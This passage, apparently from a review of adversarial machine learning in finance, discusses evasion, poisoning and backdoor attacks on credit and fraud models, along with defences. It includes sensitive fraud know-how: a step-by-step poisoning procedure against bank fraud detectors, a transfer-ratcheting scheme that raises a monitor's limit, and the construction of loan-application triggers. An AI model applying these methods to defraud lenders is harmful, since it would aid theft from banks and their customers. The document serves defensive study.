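A surrogate model removes the need for most of those queries. The attacker trains it on data that resemble the target's, runs the attack on it as often as necessary and submits only the resulting records to the target. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) measure success by the transfer rate, which is the share of records that fool the surrogate and then fool the target.

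*Foe for Fraud* reports a transfer rate of 94 percent. Its data are 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The researchers ran FGSM against a logistic regression, which cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92 to 56 percent. They then gave 36 of the successful altered frauds to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and has no gradient to follow. The forest classified 34 of them as legitimate.

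Two aspects of the study's design make the attack look easier than it would be for a criminal. Both models learned from the same dataset, so the surrogate was unusually close to its target. The attack also changed features that nobody can set directly. To protect cardholders, the data's publisher had replaced all the original fields except time and amount with 28 abstract combinations of them. In the paper's example, the attack moved each of the 28 by about 2.2 units, while the amount fell from $19.73 to $17.53. The study does not show that any real purchase would produce those 28 values.

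The live trial by Cartella and colleagues is a better guide to practice. The production system gave 35 of the 44 altered frauds a lower risk score than the originals, but only 6 scored low enough to pass automatically. The team suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate to allow for its differences from the production model. That would probably require larger changes, which an investigator is more likely to notice.

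In their experiments on German loans, standard attack software failed every time until the team gave it the model's real threshold of 0.192. The software assumes a threshold of 0.5, so it had been stopping too early. Even with the right threshold, one of the algorithms put impossible values in 87 percent of the fields it changed until the team added further rules.

Michele Carminati and others also studied surrogates, in a banking experiment that Lunghi and colleagues describe. The attacker in that experiment could choose only the time and amount of a payment, which is closer to what a real fraudster does than changing 28 abstract numbers. In all three experiments, however, the attacker already had good data to build the surrogate. Any fraud that the model misses can also be used to retrain it, labelled as a legitimate payment.

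### What people did in Kenya

All of these attacks are computer simulations, except for the 44 payments. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) instead studied how people respond to a scoring rule. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, participants enrolled at an office in Nairobi and installed a smartphone app that recorded data about them. Each week they received a new "challenge", which used either an ordinary decision rule or one the researchers had designed to resist manipulation.

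*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes an experiment with an app that imitated parts of an application for digital credit. Participants earned a reward if the app classified them as high earners. Those who could see the coefficients of the classification rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts. The behaviour of those who could not see the coefficients varied even more, and often did not change in the right direction.

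FGSM, by contrast, moves every feature in the right direction every time, so simulated success rates are likely to overstate what ordinary applicants achieve on their own, particularly when the lender keeps its rule secret. They may better reflect organised fraud, where one person with a surrogate model can tell many others what to enter.

The experiment is also better evidence about gaming than about lying, because participants had to change how they behaved, which takes effort and is easy to get wrong. Typing a higher income into an application form takes no practice, and most people can guess that lenders prefer higher incomes.

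Secrecy seems to offer some protection, but it also harms honest applicants. If the woman in the example does not know how heavily utilisation counts, she cannot tell whether paying off $4,000 would get her the loan.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds simulated attacks, with their correct labels, to the data from which a model learns. In its standard form, the training procedure looks for weights θ that

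minimise the average of max J(θ, x + d, y), where the maximum runs over every d in A(x).

The model learns from the most damaging allowed version of each case. Checking every possible change would take too long, so in practice FGSM or PGD approximates that version.

Niewzwaag and colleagues retrained their models on sets made up of 80 percent genuine loans and 20 percent attacked ones, then tested every version against every attack. These are the AUC figures for the transformer:

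| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM protected the model very well against FGSM, partly against DeepFool and not at all against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on salt-and-pepper noise gave no protection against the gradient attacks. Training on the mixture worked well against all of them. The same pattern held for loans from a second platform, Prosper.

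The figure of 0.980 is suspicious because it is well above the model's score on honest data, and lying should not make borrowers easier to rank. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute it to FGSM moving the changeable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attack also appears to have left good borrowers' records alone, since the model approved exactly as many of them as before, so the shift marked out the defaulters. A real applicant could lie by a different amount and would not carry this mark. The smaller gain from DeepFool training is probably more meaningful, because DeepFool's changes have no fixed size.

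Other results vary widely. In Baviskar's study, adversarial training raised AUC under PGD only from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss from the attack, though Baviskar calls the benefit substantial. The training did markedly narrow the gap between predicted and actual default rates, to about 3 percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues found that two of their three networks became almost immune on the Lending Club data, correctly refusing 66 and 71 percent of bad loans under attack, while the third refused only 15 percent. The attacks they used in training ignored the rules on valid records, so they took little computation to produce.

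In *FraudBench*, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club loans, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, from 0.105 under attack to 0.316. The network had scored 0.308 without any attack. However, *FraudBench* used the same family of attack for training and testing, so this result may have the same weakness as the 0.980 result.

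FGSM training can make a model less accurate on honest applicants even when its AUC barely changes. On unaltered loans, the AUC of Niewzwaag and colleagues' neural network fell only from 0.901 to 0.897 after the training. But the share of defaults it caught fell from 77.3 to 68.4 percent, because the model had become more lenient at the same threshold. The lender would need to choose a new threshold after the training, or it could lose more to ordinary defaults than it saved on manipulation.

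The lender also has to guess how much its attackers can spend. When Kireev and colleagues trained models against an attacker with a small budget, an attacker with a large budget still made a high profit. On a set of home loans, some versions of this training even increased the profit of an attacker who spent more on the most valuable cases. Training that prioritized those cases worked better. One version, which tolerated attacker profits of up to $1 million per loan, cut the attacker's success rate by 40 percent without reducing accuracy.

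### Verifying inputs and constraining the model

A lender can also make a feature harder to change. If it takes income from a payslip or bank records, the false $90,000 no longer works unless the applicant can forge the evidence. This protects against every attack on that feature, whatever algorithm produced the attack, but it doesn't prevent the higher card limit.

Verifying income takes staff time and loses business, since some honest applicants have no payslip and others will go to a faster lender. The lender could reduce both by first scoring each applicant with a cautious estimate of income, say $50,000, and asking for proof only from those who would be refused at that figure but approved at the one they stated. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.1 and no recent applications has a risk of about 3 percent at an income of $50,000, so a lie about income would not affect the decision.

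Checking that a value looks normal is much weaker than checking that it is true. In the credit example, an income of $90,000 would pass the first check whether or not it was true. *FraudBench* tested a defence that clipped any number more than three standard deviations from the average. It made no difference on Lending Club loans, and on the two payment datasets with rules the model did worse than with no defence.

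At the other extreme, the lender can drop every feature that applicants can change. Kireev and colleagues used such a model as a benchmark because it is immune to their attacks, so a defence that loses more accuracy is not worth using. Dropping these features reduced accuracy from 77.5 to 77.3 percent on a dataset of Twitter accounts and from 75.5 to 68.5 percent on payments. On home loans, where the team treated 28 of the 33 features as changeable, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 55.6 percent, not much better than guessing.

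A monotone model offers more limited protection. The lender fixes the direction in which each feature can affect the score, so higher utilisation can never lower the predicted risk and higher income can never raise it. Complex models sometimes break these rules where they had little training data, so an applicant might get approved by adding a debt or stating a lower income. Gradient attacks are good at finding such cases. A monotone model rules them out, so the attacker has to make the applicant look better on at least one feature, which is usually harder to do and easier to check.

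The model in the example is already monotone, so monotonicity does not stop those attacks. It can also reduce accuracy where the true relationship changes direction. For example, a borrower who never uses a card may be riskier than one who uses it a little and pays it off, and a monotone model could not represent this. *FraudBench* did not test monotone models, so its comparison of defences does not show how much monotonicity helps.

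### Rules designed for strategic applicants

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who know the rule and respond to it. A lender chooses a rule, and each applicant then changes their features for as long as the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The lender tries to choose the rule that will work best after everyone has responded.

In a simple version, suppose each one-point drop in the log-odds is worth $600 to an applicant. If the weight on income is 0.03 per thousand dollars, each extra thousand she claims is worth $18. Suppose also that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the lie, so that overstating income by m thousand dollars costs her 0.225 × m² dollars. The next thousand then costs about 0.45 × m dollars, and she stops when this reaches $18, at m = 40, which gives the false income of $90,000.

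If the lender halves the weight to 0.015, each extra thousand is worth only $9 to her and she stops at m = 20. Her lie is half as large and each dollar of it counts half as much, so its effect on her log-odds falls by three quarters, from 1.2 to 0.3. The lender can therefore gain a lot by putting less weight on features that are easy to manipulate and more on those that are harder to manipulate. Banks that adjust their assets to suit a supervisor's model make a similar calculation.

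Björkegren and colleagues applied this idea in Kenya. They modelled how hard it was for people to change different kinds of behaviour and used those estimates to choose the weights. Rules built this way did better in the field than standard machine-learning rules, and the method is meant to work even when the rule is fully public. The paper's latest version has a more cautious title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

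Reducing a weight discards some useful information, because income does help to predict repayment. At a weight of 0.015, an applicant who really earns $90,000 gets half as much credit for it as before. If few people lie, the lender loses accuracy and gains little protection. It also has to find out how hard each feature is to change, which took a large field experiment in Kenya, and the difficulty will differ between applicants.

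These differences between people are the main difficulty. If every applicant overstated income by exactly $40,000, the lender could add 1.2 to everyone's log-odds and lose nothing. But only some applicants lie. Suppose the lender expects everyone to gain 1.2 and tightens its limit to match, from 10 percent to about 3 percent. An honest applicant with a true risk of 5 percent is now refused, while one who lies successfully still gets a loan. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* criticizes the standard theory more generally for assuming that all applicants respond perfectly. Rules that are optimal under this assumption can do serious harm when people behave in other ways, as they did in Kenya.

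## Poisoning: corrupting the data a model learns from

Suppose a bank's monitor blocks any transfer above 1.5 times the largest one it has accepted from that customer. The largest is €200, so the limit is €300. Every two weeks the bank retrains the monitor, which here just means recalculating the limit from the new largest transfer. A thief who controls the account sends exactly the limit shortly before each retraining.

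| Round | Thief sends | Limit after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 | €450 |
| 2 | €450 | €675 |
| 3 | €675 | €1,012.50 |
| 4 | €1,012.50 | €1,518.75 |
| 5 | €1,518.75 | about €2,278 |

After n rounds the limit is €300 × 1.5ⁿ. With five transfers at the limit, the thief has taken about €3,956, compared with €1,500 if the bank had never retrained the monitor.

The thief did not need access to the bank's database, because each successful evasion became poisoned training data when the monitor was retrained. Biarese's *AdvBench* (2022–23), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, points out that the same happens with any fraud detector a bank periodically retrains. The bank can't simply stop retraining, because honest customers' spending changes too, and a monitor whose limit stayed at €300 would block a customer whose rent had gone up to €350.

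### Three routes into the training data

Accepted frauds are one route. An attacker with more access can flip labels or alter features directly, and then needs far fewer records.

A fraud detector might sort transfers into groups and use the past share of frauds in each group as its estimate of risk. If 100 of 1,000 first-time transfers to foreign accounts were frauds, the estimate for that group is 10 percent. The bank stops more of these transfers for a manual check when the estimate is higher, so an attacker wants to lower it to 8 percent.

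| Route | What happens | Records needed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | An investigator marks known frauds as "legitimate" | 20 | 80 / 1,000 = 8% |
| Altered features | Someone with database access changes the destination of known frauds to a domestic account | 22 | 78 / 978 = just under 8% |
| Accepted frauds | New frauds get past the detector and the bank records them as legitimate | 250 | 100 / 1,250 = 8% |

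The third route takes more than ten times as many records, but it requires only stolen accounts, and the attacker also makes money from every accepted fraud. It also does the most damage to the estimate. The true share of frauds in the group is now 350 out of 1,250, or 28 percent, while the model estimates 8 percent.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) draws similar distinctions for models that predict a number, such as the size of a loss. Some attackers can change only the labels, some only the features, and some both. The paper measures the size of an attack as the poisoned share of the final training set, which in the third row is 250 out of 1,250, or 20 percent. A larger share does more damage but is easier to notice, and a bank that notices may throw the whole training set away. The paper also considers attackers who poison a significant fraction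 of the data, on the grounds that training data often come from sensors and industrial equipment that attackers could compromise. That argument applies less to a bank's own payment records.

Some attacks that researchers class as feature poisoning do not change the model. Zeng and colleagues, for example, include in this category an experiment by Scott Alfeld and others on natural-gas price forecasts. The attacker altered recent prices, within a total limit of 10 percent. Because each predicted price fed into the next, these changes produced spikes or dips in the forecast on the dates the attacker chose. The model had already been trained and did not learn from the altered prices, so the attack was evasion.

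### The two-level problem

An attacker who wants to do the most damage with the fewest records faces the bilevel, or two-level, problem described earlier. In words: choose the training set that leads to the best result for the attacker, given that the bank will then choose the model that best fits that training set. In symbols, with θ for the model's weights and L for its total error on the training data, the attacker chooses D′ from R(D) so as to

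maximise G(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D′).

As before, R(D) contains the training sets the attacker can produce, and G measures the attacker's gain. The bank solves the inner problem whenever it trains the model, and the attacker has to predict its solution.

In the example of foreign transfers the inner problem has a simple answer, the share of frauds, so the attacker can find the number of records by division. A logistic regression or a neural network has no such formula. The attacker could train a new model for every possible D′ and compare the results, but there are far too many possibilities. A more practical method starts with one poisoned record, x, and calculates how a small change to it would move the trained weights:

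dθ\*/dx = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂θ∂x

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. The formula holds because the slope of L is zero at the minimum. A small change to x makes the slope nonzero, and the weights shift until it is zero again. The attacker multiplies the formula's result by the slope of G to find which change to x would help most, makes a small change in that direction, retrains the model and repeats.

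If the model's only weight is the average of n records, the formula gives 1/n. Adding €1,000 to one of 500,000 records raises the average by a fifth of a cent. A bank with many records therefore has some natural protection against attacks on the whole model, but much less where the model relies on a small group of records or on one customer's history.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests a version of the problem that should take less computation to solve. Its datasets include one on whether the S&P 500 share index will rise or fall, and others on spam, counterfeit banknotes and breast cancer. The attack can give poisoned records any values between 0 and 1 after rescaling, including combinations that could not occur in reality, so the damage to the training objective is an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve. According to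 the paper, an effective attack is enough to show whether poisoning does harm, even if it isn't the best possible one. A thief doesn't need the best attack either, and the thief at the start of this section didn't solve an optimisation problem.

### Flipped labels in insurance claims

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest on data from one million insurance claims, first with the original labels and then with 5 percent of them flipped at random.

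| | Original labels | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught (recall) | 88% | 47% |
| Share of fraud alerts that were correct (precision) | 79% | 38% |
| Honest claims wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |

These figures are inconsistent. If the poisoned model still cleared 97.2 percent of honest claims, its accuracy could be as low as 74.5 percent only if about 45 percent of all claims were fraudulent. More than 90 percent of its alerts would then have been correct, not 38 percent. The other three figures imply an accuracy of about 95 percent. The fall in recall may still be right, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

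It is also unclear how many labels the team changed. One passage describes flipping 5 percent of both fraud and non-fraud labels, while another describes flipping 5 percent of fraud labels. If 3 percent of a million claims were frauds, flipping 5 percent of the fraud labels would change 1,500 records, and flipping 5 percent of both kinds would change 50,000. In the second case, the 48,500 honest claims labelled as frauds would outnumber the 28,500 real frauds that kept their label. This would explain much more easily why the model got so much worse, but the attacker would need very wide access.

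A random forest was far more robust in Khan and Abusaqer (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which used images of handwritten digits and clothes. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random reduced the forest's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 5 to 7 points for a logistic regression. A forest averages many trees, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. However, these datasets had ten classes of equal size, and a flipped label could change to any of the other nine. When fraud is rare, random flips mostly mislabel honest records as fraud, and these can outnumber the real frauds. The image results are therefore weak evidence that a forest would protect an insurer.

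Random flipping on this scale should at least show up in the test results, but the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that by then the victim has already paid for the training.

### Flipped labels in share prices

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can hide the damage better. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) used daily Google share prices from 2006 to 2018. Their neural network took 30 days of price changes as input and produced a buy or sell recommendation based on the expected price two weeks later.

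The team first trained a model on clean data and simulated trading to find the profit or loss on each 30-day window. They then flipped the labels on the least profitable 10 percent of windows, from "buy" to "sell" or the reverse. A new model trained on these data learned to treat some of the costliest trades as good ones. In the simulation, a profit of $2,748 became a loss of $915, while accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, but a trader loses much more on some mistakes than on others. A lender has the same problem if its validation counts a missed default on a $500,000 loan the same as one on a $5,000 loan.

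Zeng and colleagues report this result as an increase in losses of more than 130 percent. But the clean model made a profit, so the figure appears to be the 133 percent fall in profit.

The experiment covers one share, and some of the effect may be chance. The model's error on clean data (its average loss) was 4.95 in the team's evasion experiments and 2.65 when they retrained it for this one, a difference they attributed to random starting weights. Poisoning raised the error from 2.65 to 5.8, an increase not much larger than the gap between the two clean models. The attacker also needed full access to the model and the training labels, so the threat comes from employees or from someone who has broken into the bank's systems.

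### The attack on an Italian bank's detectors

In the most thorough experiment on financial poisoning, the attacker uses the retraining loop without changing any labels. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), from the Politecnico di Milano, used two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, one covering about 54,000 customers in 2012–13 and the other about 58,500 in 2014–15. The data contained very few real frauds, so the team added artificial ones, bringing frauds to about 1 percent of each set.

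The researchers built six fraud detectors from the later data and gave the attacker the older transfers to build a surrogate model. The detectors caught more than 90 percent of ordinary frauds, but only 12 to 21 percent of their alerts were correct. A bank that tolerates so many false alarms should be relatively hard to attack.

The simulated attacker had malware on the devices of 30 randomly chosen customers and could watch their transfers and make new ones in their names. The attack ran for two months and repeated the same steps:

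1. Study the victim's past transfers to learn the usual amounts and times.
2. Write a fraudulent transfer that fits the pattern, and score it on the surrogate.
3. If the surrogate rejects it, lower the amount and try again. Give up if the amount becomes too small to be worth stealing.
4. Send the transfers that the surrogate accepts. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes that victim's account and the attacker loses it.
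5. Wait for the bank to retrain, then return to the remaining victims with larger or more frequent transfers.

The attacker followed one of three strategies. The greedy strategy raised amounts fastest, the conservative one raised them slowly but added more transfers, and the third was in between. The bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. Recent transfers counted for more in training, so a four-month-old transfer had about half the weight of a new one.

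The attackers also differed in what they knew about the detector. The white-box attacker knew everything. The grey-box attacker knew its features and retraining schedule, but not its algorithm or training data. The black-box attacker knew none of this, but had older transfers from the same bank, which a real outsider would find hard to get. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that using these transfers made the surrogate more similar to its target.

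The table gives the total stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks. Each range covers the three strategies, and each result is an average of three simulations.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42–65 | 65–105 | 265–347 |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | 47–63 | 51–60 | 213–328 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 147–265 | 117–190 | 363–468 |
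| Neural network | 218–309 | 253–310 | 461–555 |
| Logistic regression | 231–300 | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Support vector machine | 187–350 | 206–305 | 836–1,029 |

The choice of detector made more difference than whether the attacker knew its features. A black-box attacker took about five times as much from the support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a straight boundary, as from the random forest. The detectors had similar recall on ordinary frauds, 90 and 94 percent, so a normal test would not have revealed the gap.

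In the black-box and grey-box attacks, the bank eventually froze the accounts of 53 to 91 percent of victims. The surrogate had already rejected about nine in ten of the attacker's drafts, and 49 to 83 percent of the transfers the attacker sent got through. The white-box attacker was never caught, because the surrogate was an exact copy of the detector and the attacker sent only transfers that the surrogate accepted.

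The poisoning rates that Paladini and colleagues report imply that the black-box and grey-box attackers placed only about 55 to 114 frauds among roughly 476,000 transfers. This bears on the earlier disagreement over whether a fraud ring could insert enough records to matter. The attack only had to make larger transfers look normal for 30 people, so it did not need to degrade the whole detector, which Lunghi and colleagues doubted a ring could do.

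It is less certain that retraining made the frauds look normal. Many of the detectors' features summarise a customer's own history, such as the amount sent to a recipient in the past 30 days. An accepted fraud enters that history and can make the next fraud look ordinary even if the model's weights stay the same. Both schedules in the experiment involved retraining, so it cannot separate the two effects. For most detectors, the choice between weekly and two-weekly retraining made no substantial difference, which suggests that much of the effect came from the customer's history. The neural network was an exception: when it was retrained weekly, the white-box attacker stole €729,000 to €914,000, almost double the amount under the two-weekly schedule.

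Another reason the totals are probably too high is that the simulation doesn't let victims spot the fraud on a bank statement and complain. A victim is safe only once the detector flags a fraud. The largest black-box theft averages about €11,700 per victim, which many people would notice within two months.

Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), describes a related attack that stole even larger sums. The attacker combined several models into one surrogate and targeted 15 victims for up to eight weeks. With full knowledge and a conservative strategy, the attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers to Italian accounts. The top figure is over €165,000 per victim, which makes it even harder to believe that no victim would complain. Transfers to foreign accounts,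 which detectors treat as more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000.

Biarese tried FGSM and other gradient methods in the same kind of simulation. Except in the white-box case, they stole far less than methods that use only the surrogate's decision, such as lowering the amount until the surrogate approves it. Biarese suggests this was because the gradient methods needed a different, less accurate surrogate.

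### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence based on adversarial training. The bank takes legitimate transfers and changes the details that a thief cannot easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet address. It leaves the amount and time unchanged, since a careful thief would imitate those. It labels the altered transfers as fraud and adds the ones its current detector misses to the training data. The bank repeats this each time it retrains the detector.

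These are the average changes in the amount stolen:

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |

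The defence worked mainly by catching the first fraud against each victim, before the attacker could poison anything, and was worse at catching later ones. For the support vector machine, the greedy black-box attacker's takings grew faster from week to week than without the defence, although the total was 91 percent lower. The defence increased losses in one case, where the conservative black-box attacker stole 32 percent more against the random forest with an anomaly detector.

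False alarms rose by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the detector. If a detector already wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 honest transfers, that adds roughly 670 to 4,100 more. Whether the defence justifies these extra false alarms depends on how common such attacks are, which nobody has measured. The defence also assumes that the bank starts with clean data and knows broadly how the attacker works. A thief who controlled the victim's own device could send the transfer from the usual internet address, which would make the imitation frauds a poorer guide to real ones.

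Ordinary adversarial training with FGSM changed the amount stolen from the neural network by only −6 to +13 percent, probably because FGSM's changes look nothing like a real thief's transfers.

### Removing suspicious records

Data sanitisation means finding and removing poisoned records before training. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists two common methods. One removes outliers, the records that lie far from the rest. The other, Reject On Negative Impact, removes records that make the model less accurate.

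Outlier removal works poorly when the poison resembles normal behaviour. Suppose the bank in the first example excludes from the training data any transfer more than 1.2 times the previous largest. The filter removes the thief's €300 transfer but would accept one of €240. If the thief raises each transfer by 20 percent, the limit reaches about €746 after five rounds instead of €2,278, and about €1,858 after ten, so the filter slows the attack but doesn't stop it. It also excludes an honest customer's first payment of €280, so the limit no longer keeps up with real changes in spending.

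Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier filters against their attack. Across the black-box and grey-box tests, the average amount stolen changed by between −32 and +46 percent, so the filters gave no consistent benefit. They attribute the variation to which victims the attacker happened to pick. The attacker had chosen amounts and times to match each victim's habits, so the frauds were not outliers.

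Rejecting records that reduce accuracy would probably work no better here. The 30 victims were about one in 2,000 of the bank's customers, so a model could become much too lenient towards them with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

Checking labels by hand works well only against crude attacks. If someone has flipped 5 percent of labels, rechecking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flipped label. For the same chance of finding one of 100 frauds among 476,000 transfers, the bank would have to recheck about 14,000, and it might have to ask the customer about each one. It would do better to check the records where an attacker would gain most from a wrong label, such as large payments to new recipients that the detector only just accepted.

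### Trusted data and slower retraining

A bank can keep a small set of records that experts have checked and nobody can add to without approval. Training only on this set would keep the monitor's limit at €300, but the set would soon be out of date. It is more useful as a fixed test. If the bank knows that a €500 transfer from this customer should be flagged, it can try one on the monitor after every retraining. The test fails after the second round, when the limit reaches €675, and the bank can investigate before the limit rises further. However, a test on one customer's account would not detect poisoning aimed at another.

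The bank can also wait before it learns from new payments. If it holds each accepted transfer for eight weeks before adding it to the training data, the five rounds take 40 weeks instead of eight, which gives the customer about nine monthly statements in which to notice the theft. The simulations of weekly and two-weekly retraining did not test this, because neither schedule gave a customer much time to complain and the simulated customers never did. Waiting makes the detector slower to adapt to new habits. The bank could reduce this effect by holding back only the payments it believes are legitimate and learning from confirmed frauds straight away.

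Waiting to retrain does not protect a model that doesn't need retraining. A tabular foundation model, a general model for data in rows and columns, makes predictions from labelled examples that the user supplies with each new case. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies attackers who relabel malicious examples as benign among these examples. If a bank used such a model and supplied last week's payments as the examples, an accepted fraud could influence its decisions without retraining. The bank would have to apply the waiting period to the examples.

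In staged retraining, the new model first runs alongside the old one without making decisions, and staff look at the cases where the two disagree. In the first example, they would see a list of transfers between €300 and €450 that only the new monitor accepts. But an attacker who poisons the data gradually may change each new model too little for staff to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and others on artificial data, in which the attacker added a few records in every round. The error rate was 0.21 percent after five rounds, 0.73 percent after ten and 30 percent after fifteen. A bank that compared each model only with the one before could have approved the first ten without concern, so it should also compare each new model with one from several months earlier.

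### Provenance and rollback

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from, who labelled it and how it has changed since. It lets a bank judge records in groups, such as all those labelled by one investigator. Each label may look reasonable on its own, but if customers later dispute 8 percent of the payments that the investigator closed as legitimate, against 1 percent for colleagues, the bank has a reason to recheck all of those payments.

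According to Kure and colleagues, Nathalie Baracaldo and others showed in 2017 that using provenance to filter training data caught more poison than existing methods. Kure and colleagues add that full provenance records may not be available and that nobody had tested the method on very large datasets. The method is better suited to catching a dishonest employee or data vendor than a thief using stolen accounts, because the thief's transfers come from the same customers and systems as honest ones. To catch thieves, the bank would have to group payments by something they share, such as a recipient account, but thieves can spread the money over many accounts.

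Once a bank finds poisoned data, it can roll back, which means returning to an earlier model or retraining without the bad records. It has to find all of them. If it deletes only the last of the thief's five transfers, of €1,518.75, the largest remaining transfer is €1,012.50 and the limit is still about €1,519. The limit returns to €300 only if the bank deletes all five. The bank must also correct the customer histories from which the detector calculates its features, or the earlier model will still treat the thief's recipient as familiar.

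Rolling back to a model from before the attack avoids the search, but it also discards what the model has since learned about new frauds. To roll back, the bank needs saved copies of old models and their training data, and an estimate of when the attack began. None of the experiments on bank transfers, insurance claims or share prices tested rollback, so there is no measure of how much of the damage it would undo or how long it would take.

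## Hidden triggers planted in training data or supplied models

Suppose someone with access to a lender's training data adds 1,000 invented loans to 100,000 real ones. The invented borrowers have varied incomes and debts, but they all asked for an amount ending in $37, gave a boat as the purpose and had spent 11 months at their current address. They also all repaid in full. Hardly any real applicants submit these details together, so the model learns from the invented loans that the combination indicates a safe borrower. Anyone who later fills in the form that way gets a loan.

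The combination is the trigger, and the rule the model has learned about it is the backdoor. In the logistic regression used earlier to explain evasion, the backdoor would be one extra term, −8 × (trigger present). An applicant who has used her whole card limit, made five recent applications and earns $20,000 has log-odds of default of 5.1, or a probability of 99 percent. With the trigger, her log-odds fall to −2.9 and the probability to 5 percent, below the lender's 10 percent limit. She has told the truth about her income and debts, so checking them would not expose her.

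If t(x) is application x with the trigger added, the attacker wants f(t(x)) = 0, an approval, for every x, and wants f(x) to stay the same for every application without the trigger. The second aim separates a backdoor from ordinary poisoning. It also keeps the usual accuracy figures steady, because hardly any loan in the held-out data contains the trigger.

### Label flipping and backdoors compared

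Khan and Abusaqer also planted a backdoor in the images from their label-flipping experiments, discussed earlier. They stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square into the corner of 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy on clean images, in percentage points, and the share of stamped test images that the model put in class 0.

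| Model | Worst loss from label flipping | Worst loss from the backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.95 | 96.7–98.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 6.60 | 3.30 | 99.3–99.6% |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.70 | 99.2–100% |

The random forest averages out scattered label errors, but the backdoor worked on it almost every time. The stamped images all carry the same square and the same false label, so every tree learns to associate the two.

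A trigger is easier to plant in digit images than in loan applications. The corner of a digit image is nearly always black, so an attacker can add a mark there that no clean image contains. A loan form has no such unused space, so the attacker has to build the trigger from fields that real applicants also fill in.

### A trigger built from ordinary fields

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed a backdoor for tables that mix numbers with categories. Gradient methods need values that they can nudge up or down, and a loan purpose is not such a value. CatBack therefore turns each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

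r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. If 5,001 loans are for debt consolidation, 2,001 for home improvement and 501 for cars, CatBack encodes the three purposes as 0, 0.6 and 0.9. If there are also 501 medical loans, CatBack adds a small offset to distinguish them from car loans and encodes them as 0.91.

The attacker trains a model on the converted table and searches for a single list of changes that, added to any record, raises the model's confidence in the answer the attacker wants. The search penalises values far from each field's most common value, so the altered records look ordinary. The attacker then applies the changes to a random share of the records, relabels them, rounds each number to the nearest real category and translates the table back into words. The victim receives a normal-looking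 dataset and trains a model on it as usual.

The team tried this on five datasets with four kinds of model, poisoning 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the records. These are the success rates at 1 percent:

| Dataset | Records | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census data on high and low earners | 32,561 | 83–99% |
| A bank's marketing campaign | 11,162 | 85–99%, apart from one result of 10% |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 99.9–100% |
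| Card payments | 284,807 | 99.7–100% |
| Particle physics (Higgs boson) | 11 million | 95–100% |

The 10 percent may be a misprint, since the same model reached 100 percent at every higher poisoning rate. Accuracy on clean records usually stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

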